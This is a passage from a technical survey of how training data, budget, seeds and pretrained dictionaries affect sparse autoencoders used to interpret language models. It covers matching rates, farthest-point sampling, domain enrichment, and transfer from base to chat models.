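If we match each latent in A to its nearest neighbour in B, all three matches have a cosine above 0.7, but A1 and A2 both match B1. One-to-one matching chooses the set of pairs with the highest total cosine, using each latent only once. Here the pairs are A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 2.35, and A2's match has a cosine of only 0.60. With thousands of latents, there are too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

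The researchers then repeat the procedure with the encoder directions. Suppose it selects the same pairs, with cosines of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.50. All three latents in A now have an agreed counterpart. Only A1 is a strict match, which requires both cosines to be at least 0.7.

| Model | SAE | Agreed counterpart, 5M and 50M | Strict match, 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 67% and 83% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
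| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 76% and 85% | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 47% and 69% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 74% and 80% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 66% and 85% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 70% and 82% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |

Strict matches increased with the budget in every row, unlike most of the benchmark scores. The threshold of 0.7 also hides gradual progress. For the BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen with 5 million activations, 1 percent of latents passed at 0.7, 7 percent at 0.5 and 34 percent at 0.3. The average decoder cosine between matched latents on Gemma was 0.454 at that budget, whereas nearest neighbours in two random dictionaries of this size would average less than 0.1. The small-budget SAEs had clearly learned something related to the reference, but many latents pointed well away from their counterparts.

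### What else changed with the budget

Even the SAEs trained on only 5 million activations used activations drawn from 500 million tokens of text, so the smaller budgets did not reduce the number of forward passes. Running the model on just 5 million tokens would give the same number of activations, but from a hundredth as much text, and many would come from neighbouring tokens. SAEs trained on those activations could be worse.

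The paper also doesn't make clear how long each SAE trained. It reports that every budget had the same number of optimiser steps, that each batch held 2,048 activations, and that the SAEs used each activation once. These three statements can't all be true, because at that batch size 500 million activations supply about 244,000 steps and 5 million supply only about 2,400.

If the shortest runs stopped at 2,400 steps, the ReLU SAEs would have been about halfway through a 5,000-step phase in which the sparsity penalty rises to full strength, but their sparsity suggests they completed it. With the strongest penalty and 16,384 latents, the Gemma SAE had 83 active latents per token after 5 million activations and 84 after 500 million. With half that penalty, it had 271 after 500 million. Ghosh and colleagues may have shortened the phase, used smaller batches, or reused activations.

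If each activation was used only once, the 5-million SAEs had a hundredth of the training as well as a hundredth of the data, and either could explain why only 2 percent of latents matched. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for sixteen passes over 5 million activations and found that 44 to 68 percent of live latents reappeared under a different seed. Their setup made matches more likely, because both SAEs trained on the same activations and the matching compared only decoder directions, without requiring one-to-one pairs. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that short training is much of the reason the match rate was only 2 percent.

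A further doubt is that the SAEs Ghosh and colleagues compared may have started from the same seed. They do not say whether they did, but their examples suggest it. In two of the three matched pairs of ReLU latents they describe, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). With independent seeds, the order of the latents is arbitrary, so a pair would share a position at most about once in 16,384 times. One of these two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2. Its first latent responds to the word "average" in statistical passages and its second to mathematical formatting, so a trace of shared starting weights is the likeliest reason the algorithm paired them.

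Shared starting weights would tend to inflate the match rates, because latents that barely moved during training or died early in both runs would still resemble each other.

Three more SAEs per configuration would settle most of these questions. A second reference SAE, trained on 500 million activations with a different seed, would show the highest match rate to expect. An SAE trained on 5 million activations repeated 100 times, for 500 million presentations in total, would separate the effect of data variety from that of training length. A fresh-data SAE with a different seed would remove the effect of the shared initialization.

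### When only the seed differs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an estimate of that highest match rate for other SAEs. It compares TopK SAEs that were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. By the strict rule that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents after 8 billion tokens. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

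If two full-budget runs on Pythia could reach only about 42 percent agreement, the 14.9 percent at 50 million activations is about a third of the attainable agreement, rather than the seventh it would be if full agreement were possible. This comparison is rough because Paulo and Belrose used the output of an MLP, while Ghosh and colleagues used the residual stream.

When Paulo and Belrose compared one Pythia SAE with eight others trained from different seeds, about 35 percent of its latents still matched none of them. Agreement between seeds rose with training time and fell as the SAE became wider or activated more latents per token. It was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, as in the budget experiment.

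Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its nearest counterpart in another run, however, responded to fragments of longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a person would easily recognise. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement among those dictionaries is weaker evidence than it appears.

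A less pessimistic account came in June 2026. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same billion activations and different starting weights. For each latent in one SAE they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about three-quarters of the runs. About 52 percent reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, which made them stable, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent, which made them unstable. (One-to-one matching gave nearly the same sets.)

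The unstable latents mattered less for reconstruction. They activated on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to offset the lower activation rate, reconstruction barely worsened. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

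As a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, and the main directions of variation among those of one SAE also captured those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with eight features active at a time. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and SAEs recovered them almost every time. The other twenty lay in one plane, and the latents for them reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. When several of those twenty are active, their sum is a point in the plane that many pairs of directions can produce.

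The data did contain information about the individual directions in the plane, because Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by clustering examples in which only one unstable latent was active. Standard training failed to use that information, so collecting more activations of the same kind may not help. In the GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off, from 10 percent at 1 billion tokens to about 8 percent at 10 billion.

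Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect. At an explained variance of 0.902, a JumpReLU SAE had 3.8 percent unstable latents and a TopK SAE had 11.8 percent. ReLU SAEs had less than 1 percent but reconstructed activations less well. For a researcher who needs reproducible latents, the SAE type is therefore worth considering before a tenfold increase in data. Unstable latents still matter in a study of rare features despite the weak effect on reconstruction, because rare features contribute little to reconstruction anyway.

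Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds can take far longer to develop than good reconstruction. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving within 20 passes over the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

Liu measured agreement by finding each latent's highest cosine with any latent in the other SAE and averaging the results. Even random dictionaries contain some similar directions, and in this model's 128 dimensions they score about 0.30, so the final score of 0.73 was 2.4 times chance. When reconstruction reached its plateau, agreement was still indistinguishable from chance. Liu also found that resetting dead latents raised the score to 0.888 at epoch 10. A single measurement at that point would have suggested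 excellent reproducibility, but the score later fell below that of runs without resets.

The separation also appeared in three Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Reconstruction is therefore a poor signal for when to stop training. The same caution applies to the stored-set sizes at which Koriagin and colleagues found that reconstruction and interpretability scores level off under replay.

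### What the theorem assumes

Ghosh and colleagues also proved a theorem about when a reduced-data SAE should find the same directions as a full-data one. Let the columns of W̄ and W̄′ be the decoder directions of the two SAEs, each scaled to length 1. The distance between the dictionaries is

dist(W̄, W̄′) = min over P of ‖W̄ − W̄′P‖,

where P puts the columns of the second dictionary in a different order. The distance is zero when the two contain the same directions. One SAE trains on N activations and the other on a random fraction q of them. If q stays fixed while N grows without limit, the distance tends to zero, and so does the corresponding distance for the encoders.

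The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Both SAEs have the same design and training objective.
2. The loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole population of activations, for all possible SAEs at once.
3. Training comes ever closer to the best solution for its sample as the sample grows.
4. All the best solutions for the population contain the same directions, apart from their order.

Under the first three, each SAE approaches a best solution for the population. The fourth makes those solutions the same, so the SAEs must approach each other.

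The theorem concerns two SAEs whose data both grow without limit, as even a 1 percent sample does when the full collection keeps growing. It gives no rate for judging whether 5 or 50 million activations are enough. Its third and fourth assumptions are also in dispute. If two SAEs train on identical activations and still disagree, a difference in sampling cannot be the cause. Either training stopped short of the best solution or several equally good dictionaries exist. More unique activations directly address only the second assumption, so the theorem is more useful for diagnosing disagreement than for setting a budget.

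### Good scores without learned features

Several of the tests whose scores stayed flat in the budget experiment can give good results even when there are few learned features to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the automated interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a latent can respond to one word and have an accurate description without reflecting anything the model learned.

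Reproducibility exposes this failure better. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score highly.

A second control keeps the trained language model but randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. On sparse probing with five latents, these SAEs scored only 3 to 8 percent below fully trained ones. When the decoder's directions were allowed to move slightly from their random starting values, inserting the SAE gave the language model about the same loss as inserting a fully trained ReLU SAE, and sometimes a lower one. A small-budget SAE that scores close to its reference on these measures may therefore have learned less than its scores suggest.

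Synthetic data lets researchers compare an SAE's latents with the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from known features, some of which depend on others or tend to occur together. They reproduced a problem seen in language models, where an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning good latents. One type of SAE, which chooses its latents in several steps, improved its reconstruction by using interference between features without learning the features themselves.

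For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on a version with 16,384 features. Sparse probing tracked the quality of the learned directions fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 for single features that the SAE was wide enough to learn. But probes with sixteen latents exceeded 99 percent accuracy for almost every SAE, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get a high probing score even when its directions could still improve considerably.

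Reconstruction has a further weakness in models with massive activations, which are enormous values at a few positions in the text and a few entries of the vector. They can put almost all the variance along one direction, as in the GPT-2 example earlier. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained share is

e = w e₁ + (1 − w) e₂,

where e₁ is the unexplained share along the direction and e₂ the unexplained share of everything else. An SAE that rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly has an e of about (1 − w)e₂, which is tiny when w is close to 1. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance and left 33 percent of the remaining variance unexplained. The usual score understated the error on that remainder about 890-fold.

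Their remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction after. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared across seeds from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. For an existing SAE, a researcher can compute the score without that direction and leave latents aligned with it out of any ranking, which excludes at most 4 percent of live latents. The adjustment matters more for some published dictionaries than others. The median error outside the dominant direction was 2.1 times the reported error for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

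Ghosh and colleagues were partly protected from this problem because they removed start-of-text tokens and activations with more than ten times the reference norm, and measured reconstruction by its effect on the model's predictions.

### Tests to run before cutting the budget

Training a second SAE with a different seed needs no new forward passes through the language model if the activations are on disk, so it is often the useful check that takes the least compute. Which other checks are useful depends on what the SAE is for.

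| Purpose | Test | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Replace activations inside the model | Loss recovered, plus explained variance without the dominant direction | One huge direction hides poor reconstruction of the rest |
| Detect a chosen concept | Sparse probing on many datasets, compared with an ordinary probe and a partly random SAE | The SAE adds nothing to simpler methods |
| Publish or cite individual latents | One-to-one matching between SAEs with different seeds | The latents depend on the starting weights |
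| Study a group of related latents | Comparison of the subspaces they span across seeds | The runs disagree about the region itself, beyond the choice of directions within it |
| Decide whether to collect more data | Runs with fewer unique activations but equal presentations, compared with a seed-only baseline | Short training or seed dependence passes for a lack of data |
| Decide when to stop training | Agreement between seeds at several checkpoints, compared with random dictionaries | Reconstruction settles before the latents do |
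| Claim that latents reflect what the model learned | The same SAE training on a randomly initialised copy of the model | Descriptions succeed by tracking individual words |
| Choose an SAE type | Synthetic data with known features | Reconstruction improves without recovering the features |
| Rank latents by importance | The same ranking without latents aligned with the dominant direction | The top latents are interchangeable pieces of one direction |
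| Act on a small difference in scores | Repeated evaluations and several training seeds | The difference is noise |

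## Choosing which text and which activations to use

A researcher can select training data before the forward pass, by choosing which text to run, or after it, by choosing which activations to keep. Running less text reduces computation at every stage. Dropping activations after the pass saves only disk space and SAE training, because the language model has already processed the text. For a 16k SAE on layer 15 of Llama, keeping one activation in ten lowers total computation from 7.8 to 7.1 billion operations per token of the original text, while running a tenth of the text lowers it to 0.8 billion.

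### Random and farthest-point sampling

Ghosh and colleagues tested selection after the pass. At each of their smaller budgets, they trained one set of SAEs on randomly chosen activations and another on the same number chosen by farthest-point sampling, a method for covering a space evenly:

1. Select one activation to start with.
2. For each remaining candidate, compute the distance to the nearest activation selected so far.
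3. Select the candidate for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the quota is full.

Suppose the candidates are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the quota is three. Starting from 0, the method adds 10 and then 3. A random choice of three would leave out the 10 in 40 percent of draws.

Outlying activations tend to be long vectors, since extra length puts a vector farther from most others. The 5 million activations that farthest-point sampling selected from each model were on average longer than those in the full stream, by 29 percent for Gemma-2-2B, 34 percent for Qwen3-8B and 24 percent for Pythia-160M. With 50 million, the difference fell to between 12 and 19 percent, because the method then kept one activation in ten instead of one in a hundred. Random sampling left the average length unchanged.

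Farthest-point sampling gave higher automated interpretability scores than random sampling in 79 percent of matched comparisons, but worse reconstruction. On Gemma, SAEs trained on 5 million farthest-point activations scored 0.020 to 0.023 lower on loss recovered than those trained on random samples. For one BatchTopK configuration on Qwen, 50 million farthest-point activations gave a score of 0.982, slightly below the 0.984 from 5 million random ones.

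The gain in interpretability may come partly from sparsity. In that Qwen configuration, the SAE trained on 5 million farthest-point activations used 63 latents per token, while its counterpart trained on random activations used 86. Among the Qwen SAEs trained on 500 million activations, the sparser ones, with a target of 80 active latents, scored 0.028 to 0.044 higher than those with a target of 160. A likely cause of the extra sparsity is that the farthest-point SAEs learned their activation thresholds from unusually long vectors, so fewer latents pass the threshold on ordinary text.

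Random sampling is a safer default than farthest-point sampling, because distance is a poor guide to whether an activation contains a rare feature. If ordinary activations, measured from their average, have squared length V and point in unrelated directions, the squared distance between two of them is about 2V. A rare feature with its own direction and a squared strength of 0.1V raises this to about 2.1V. An activation that is 30 percent longer than usual and has no rare feature raises it to about 2.69V, so farthest-point sampling would select the longer activation.

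Another option is to average activations instead of dropping them. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Qwen3.5-9B activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Of 1,000 sampled latents, 34.8 percent responded to a stable meaning or function rather than a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on single-token activations from the same billion tokens, the share was 17.2 percent. When cue words such as "wait" were removed, the averaged SAE still detected 66 percent of cases of backtracking in reasoning, while the single-token SAEs detected under 5 percent.

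Averages also take up 32 to 512 times less disk space than the activations they replace. But a feature active on one token in a 128-token passage contributes only 1/128 of its strength to the average, so averaging is better suited to learning features for topics than for individual words.

### Enriching the text

Choosing text before the pass can save far more. Suppose a concept occurs once per 10 million tokens in web text but once per 10,000 in a specialist corpus. The specialist corpus then provides the same number of occurrences in a thousandth of the tokens. The table uses the earlier estimate of 125 occurrences per feature and includes mixtures of the two sources.

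| Share of specialist text | Tokens per occurrence | Tokens for 125 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 1.25 billion |
| 1% | 910,000 | 114 million |
| 10% | 99,000 | 12.4 million |
| All | 10,000 | 1.25 million |

For layer 15 of Llama, the forward passes would take about five hours on one H100 with web text alone and 18 seconds with specialist text alone. In a mixture with 10 percent specialist text, the concept appears about a hundred times as often as in web text alone.

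Enrichment can also reduce the width required. Based on the threshold from the Sonnet experiments, giving the concept an even chance of getting its own latent would take about 10 million live latents with web text but only about 10,000 with the specialist corpus.

The 1.25 million tokens cover only this one concept. Once the text is rich in the concept, the amount of data needed depends on the other features the SAE has to learn. A 16k SAE needed 20 million distinct activations from web text for its reconstruction to plateau. Using narrow text may not lower that number, since a 32k SAE needed twice as many activations for mathematics as for web text.

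The thousandfold saving also applies only if the specialist corpus already exists. If a researcher has to find the text with a retrieval model of 100 million parameters, the model uses about 0.2 billion operations per candidate token. Searching 1.25 billion tokens of web text and running Llama on the best-matching thousandth would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, a 34-fold saving over running Llama on everything. Keyword search takes much less compute, but it can miss passages that express the concept in other words.

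### What specialised dictionaries gain and lose

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) ran an early test of this approach in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general web collection, then fine-tuned an existing SAE for Gemma-2B on the retrieved text. The resulting SAE disturbed the model's predictions on physics papers less than an SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection did, and its latents covered more of the rare physics terms.

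Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by shared words, especially when the test text was physics instructions instead of papers. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, which suggests the SAE was fitting the papers' style.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried giving more weight to activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. They replaced the average loss over N examples with

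(1/t) log( (1/N) Σ e^(tLᵢ) ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on one example and t sets the emphasis. With t = 1, an example with a loss of 3 influences the update e² or about 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1. They found that this covered more rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones. Since long vectors tend to have larger errors, the method may favour them much as farthest-point sampling does.

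O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 from scratch on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width, which were trained on at least 80 times as much data. The comparison favours the medical SAEs in one respect, because about 94 percent of their training examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and text this uniform is easier to reconstruct than medical writing in general. The widest SAE had about a million latents, or only 47 training activations per latent, so its reconstruction score is weak evidence of whether each latent is reliable.

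Specialising an SAE to one domain can make it fit general text less well. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, fine-tuned a general SAE on a billion tokens of United Nations debates. Explained variance rose from about 0.69 to 0.85 on the debates but fell from 0.719 to 0.515 on general text, even though the fine-tuned SAE used 81 latents per token on general text instead of 50.

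Training on narrow text can also keep an SAE from learning latents that a researcher wants. If a feature is active at a constant strength on every training token, the decoder's constant vector can represent it. An SAE trained only on French text is therefore unlikely to learn a latent for French. O'Neill and colleagues used this effect deliberately, giving all their examples the same format so that the SAE would use fewer latents for the structure of the text.

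Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical account of what changes with the text. They assume that the model builds its representations from a fixed set of directions. Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i in the training data, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. Under further conditions on sparsity and co-occurrence, an SAE with m latents and a nearly optimal loss recovers every feature for which

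pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. Enrichment helps a concept meet this condition by raising pᵢ, but features that become rarer in the new text may no longer meet it.

In one experiment, SAEs with 16,384 latents were trained on five collections of text, and any two shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. These SAEs used embeddings, which represent a whole text with one vector, so the figures may differ for SAEs trained on token activations. Different starting weights could account for some of the mismatch.

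### When the text lacks the behaviour

An SAE may have no clear latent for a behaviour that rarely occurs in its training text, even if the language model represents it well. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues showed this for refusals of harmful requests in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). They computed a "refusal direction" in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then trained two SAEs on activations from the same layer, using 400 million tokens for each. One used text from the Pile, a general text collection, and the other used chat data. Both had 32,768 latents and identical settings.

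The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the refusal direction as accurately as the chat SAE did with one. Removing that chat latent's direction from the model suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest Pile latent seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general, such as bombs and terrorists, and removing it suppressed refusals less well.

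Ordinary reconstruction scores showed a much smaller difference. The table gives explained variance, with the number of active latents in brackets.

| Training text | Tested on chat | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% (57) | 74.2% (71) |
| The Pile | 75.4% (75) | 80.8% (63) |

The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for reconstructing the refusal direction. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from chat text did better than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile. An SAE trained on only the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also beat the Pile SAE. These results come from one small model and one SAE per dataset, so they don't show how much the starting weights contributed.

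Training only on refusals might produce features that are too narrow. Someone replying in the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guessed that an SAE with few concepts to learn would use its spare latents for niche combinations of them. Mixing refusals with general text avoids this risk. Kissane and colleagues cite an experiment by Bricken and others in which adding synthetic text about bioweapons to general training data led an SAE to learn more features on that subject.

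### Which tokens to leave out

Researchers often exclude activations from the marker token at the start of each text. In a model where each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, the marker always produces the same activation. A collection of 20 million activations from 128-token passages would contain about 156,000 copies of it.

The start marker is also often an attention sink, a token that receives attention almost regardless of its content. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that massive activations occur on the same tokens as attention sinks. Delisle and Tan cite evidence that these values hardly depend on the input, so they carry little information about the text. Yet if one activation in a thousand is 100 times as long as the rest, that one activation accounts for about 91 percent of the total squared length.

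Removing the first token may not be enough, because sinks can also appear later. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a speech-recognition study in which later sink tokens had activations very similar to the start marker's. A limit on the length of activation vectors, like the one Ghosh and colleagues used, can exclude these tokens too. The limit should be applied before farthest-point sampling, which would otherwise tend to select the outliers first.

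Neither filter helps when the same few entries of the activation vector are large on nearly every token. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) documents such entries in several models. Some of these entries have a high average and vary little, which adds a nearly constant offset to the activations. Subtracting the average activation before training removes most of this offset without discarding any tokens.

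An SAE may reconstruct tokens badly if they were filtered out of its training data, so the filters should match its intended use. In the refusal study, the most important chat latents were active on the control tokens at the end of harmful requests. A filter that removed every formatting token would have discarded those activations.

### Context length and shuffling

A feature that depends on text 500 tokens earlier can't be active in a 128-token passage. Muhamed and colleagues trained their general SAEs for Pythia-70M on the first 128 tokens of each document, so the training data also came mostly from document openings. Ghosh and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens for Gemma and Pythia and 2,048 for Qwen. With a fixed number of activations, longer passages mean fewer documents. Twenty million activations come from about 156,000 passages of 128 tokens but only about 20,000 passages of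 1,024. The passages should be long enough for the behaviour under study. A researcher with spare compute can cover more documents by keeping only some of the activations from each passage.

Shuffling mixes activations from many documents into each training batch. Without it, a batch of 2,048 activations would come from two passages of 1,024 tokens, and the update would mostly fit the subjects of those passages. O'Neill and colleagues kept about 30,000 such passages in memory and refilled this buffer whenever it was half empty. In a random batch from the full buffer, about 93 percent of activations would be the only one from their passage. At 2 bytes per number, the buffer would take up about 130 GiB for Gemma-2-2B. A buffer of 1,000 passages would need only about 4.4 GiB, and a batch would still average about two activations per passage.

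## Starting from dictionaries that already exist

A researcher who studies Gemma, Llama or another widely used open model may not need to train an SAE. With a published SAE, the researcher only needs to run the model on the text under study. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), for example, applies a 16k Gemma Scope SAE for the base version of Gemma-2-9B to the instruction-tuned version. Collecting 4 billion activations for a new SAE of that kind would take about 20 hours on one H100.

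If the published SAE fits poorly, the researcher can fine-tune it, add latents for what it misses, or initialize another dictionary with its weights.

### From base models to chat models

Most published SAEs were trained on activations from base models, which developers train to predict general text. People mostly use chat models, which developers make by training a base model further. An SAE trained on the base model can work on the chat model if the further training barely changes the activations.

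He et al. tested whether SAEs trained on a base model also work on its chat version, using 64 residual-stream SAEs from Llama Scope, two for each layer. They ran about 4,000 chat histories through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced its activations with the SAEs' reconstructions. Except at the last layer, they saw no significant extra damage to predictions and no increase in active latents compared with the base model. With the wide SAE at layer 15, loss rose by 0.090 in the chat model and 0.162 in the base model. They caution that this doesn't mean the SAE fits the chat model better, since chat text may be easier to predict from damaged activations.

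*DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Base SAEs worked about as well as SAEs for the fine-tuned model at five of the six layers tested, but again not at the last layer. Studying a chat model's final layer will therefore probably require new activations.

An SAE trained on a base model can nearly match one trained on the chat model in recovering prediction loss, yet reconstruct the chat model's activations less accurately. On Mistral-7B's chat model, a base SAE with about 131,000 latents recovered 98.9 percent of the loss, against 99.0 percent for an SAE trained on the chat model. But the base SAE explained 61 percent of the variance, against 69 percent, and used 126 latents per token instead of 101. These scores exclude tokens whose activations have extremely large norms, which make up less than 1 percent of the total. With those tokens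 included, the base SAE's explained variance fell to 32 percent.

A little fine-tuning fixed most of this. After fine-tuning on 5 million activations from the chat model, the base SAE explained 65 percent of the variance on all tokens, compared with 69 percent for an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. Producing 5 million activations from the middle of a model this size takes just over a minute on an H100, so fine-tuning is worth trying before training a new SAE from scratch.

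Fine-tuning changes some models too much for an SAE trained on the base model to work well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that base SAEs lost significant quality on a fine-tuned Gemma-2b but had reasonable scores on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Some individual latents still seemed to carry over to the Gemma model.

McDougall and colleagues have already fine-tuned base SAEs for the Gemma 3 chat models. They took user prompts from two public collections, had the chat models write responses, and trained the base SAEs further on the resulting activations. They report that this converged faster than training from scratch and made each chat SAE directly comparable with its base version. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that every base SAE in the release has a chat counterpart. For finding latents connected with a behaviour,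 it recommends the residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents and 30 to 60 active per token.

Writing new responses takes more computation than processing existing text, because the model has to run through every layer to choose each token. For Llama-3.1 8B, that takes about twice as much computation as stopping at layer 15.

Chat training can also introduce features that the base SAE has no latent for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, note that many behaviours of interest first appear during fine-tuning. They study crosscoders that learn one dictionary for both the base and chat models, so a researcher can see which latents changed or emerged. Collecting the activations takes about twice as much compute, since both models have to process the text.

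### Sharing an SAE between layers

Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, neighbouring layers have similar activations. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used this similarity to train one SAE for several layers. They measured the average angular distance between activations at each pair of layers on 10 million tokens, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups of layers. They averaged the largest distance within each group over all the groups, and chose the smallest number of groups that kept this average below 0.2, because reconstruction worsened quickly above that.

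Each group's SAE trained on a billion activations, each from a random layer in the group. If A is the compute for the forward passes and T is the compute for training one SAE, the total for L layers falls from A + LT to A + GT, where G is the number of groups. The table shows results for three Pythia models and excludes the last layer, which needed its own SAE. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

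| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute, one SAE per layer | Compute, grouped | Unexplained variance, grouped | Unexplained variance, smaller SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 0.138 | 0.146 |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 0.182 | 0.188 |

The last column is for separate, narrower SAEs, one at each layer, with the same total compute as the grouped SAEs. Full-width SAEs at every layer explained about 1.5 percentage points more of the variance than the grouped ones, but used roughly twice the compute. Automated interpretability scores hardly differed.

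Grouping layers helps only researchers who need more than one layer. It reduces SAE training but not the number of forward passes. It can also save disk space, because researchers only have to store one activation per group for each token.

### Moving an SAE to a larger model

Transfer between models of different sizes needs an extra step, because their activations have different lengths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through a small and a large model from one family and learned two maps between their activations. The map down from the large model is P↓x + q↓ and the map up from the small one is P↑x + q↑, where each P is a matrix and each q a vector of offsets. An SAE for the small model, with f = σ(Ex + b) and x̂ = Wf + c, then becomes an SAE for the large one with

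E′ = EP↓, b′ = Eq↓ + b, W′ = P↑W and c′ = P↑c + q↑.

Used as it is, the new SAE performs better than a random one but clearly worse than an SAE trained on the large model. One reason is that its latents span at most as many dimensions as the small model has. In a transfer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, they span at most 2,304 of the large model's 3,584 dimensions.

On Pythia-160M, an SAE that began from a Pythia-70M dictionary reached about 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent fewer operations than one that began from random weights. That count includes training the maps between the two models, but it assumes that the activations are already stored and that someone has already trained the smaller SAE. The saving is therefore in SAE training, and the team did not show that a researcher could collect fewer activations. For narrow SAEs, training the maps took more operations than it saved.

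A good starting point may save time without improving the final dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a classical dictionary-learning algorithm that started from a TopK SAE's decoder scored 0.87 on recovery of the true features before any training, and 0.94 within five rounds. When the algorithm started from random directions, it scored 0.30 at first and took about 50 rounds to catch up. Both versions reached the same solution.

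### Building multi-layer dictionaries without duplicates

McDougall and colleagues built the starting weights of their crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders from single-layer Matryoshka dictionaries, in which the first latents form a usable smaller dictionary. They first tried joining the first latents from every layer, but this produced many duplicates because several layers often had a latent for roughly the same concept.

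They avoided the duplicates by choosing latents in order of depth:

1. Take a set of latents from the start of the earliest layer's dictionary.
2. For each one, search every later layer for the latent whose encoder direction has the largest dot product with its decoder direction. Mark those later latents as covered.
3. Go to the next layer, choose from the latents not yet marked, and repeat.

A large dot product means the early latent's output would tend to activate the later one. Dropping the later latent loses little, because a latent in these crosscoders can help reconstruct its own layer and all later ones.

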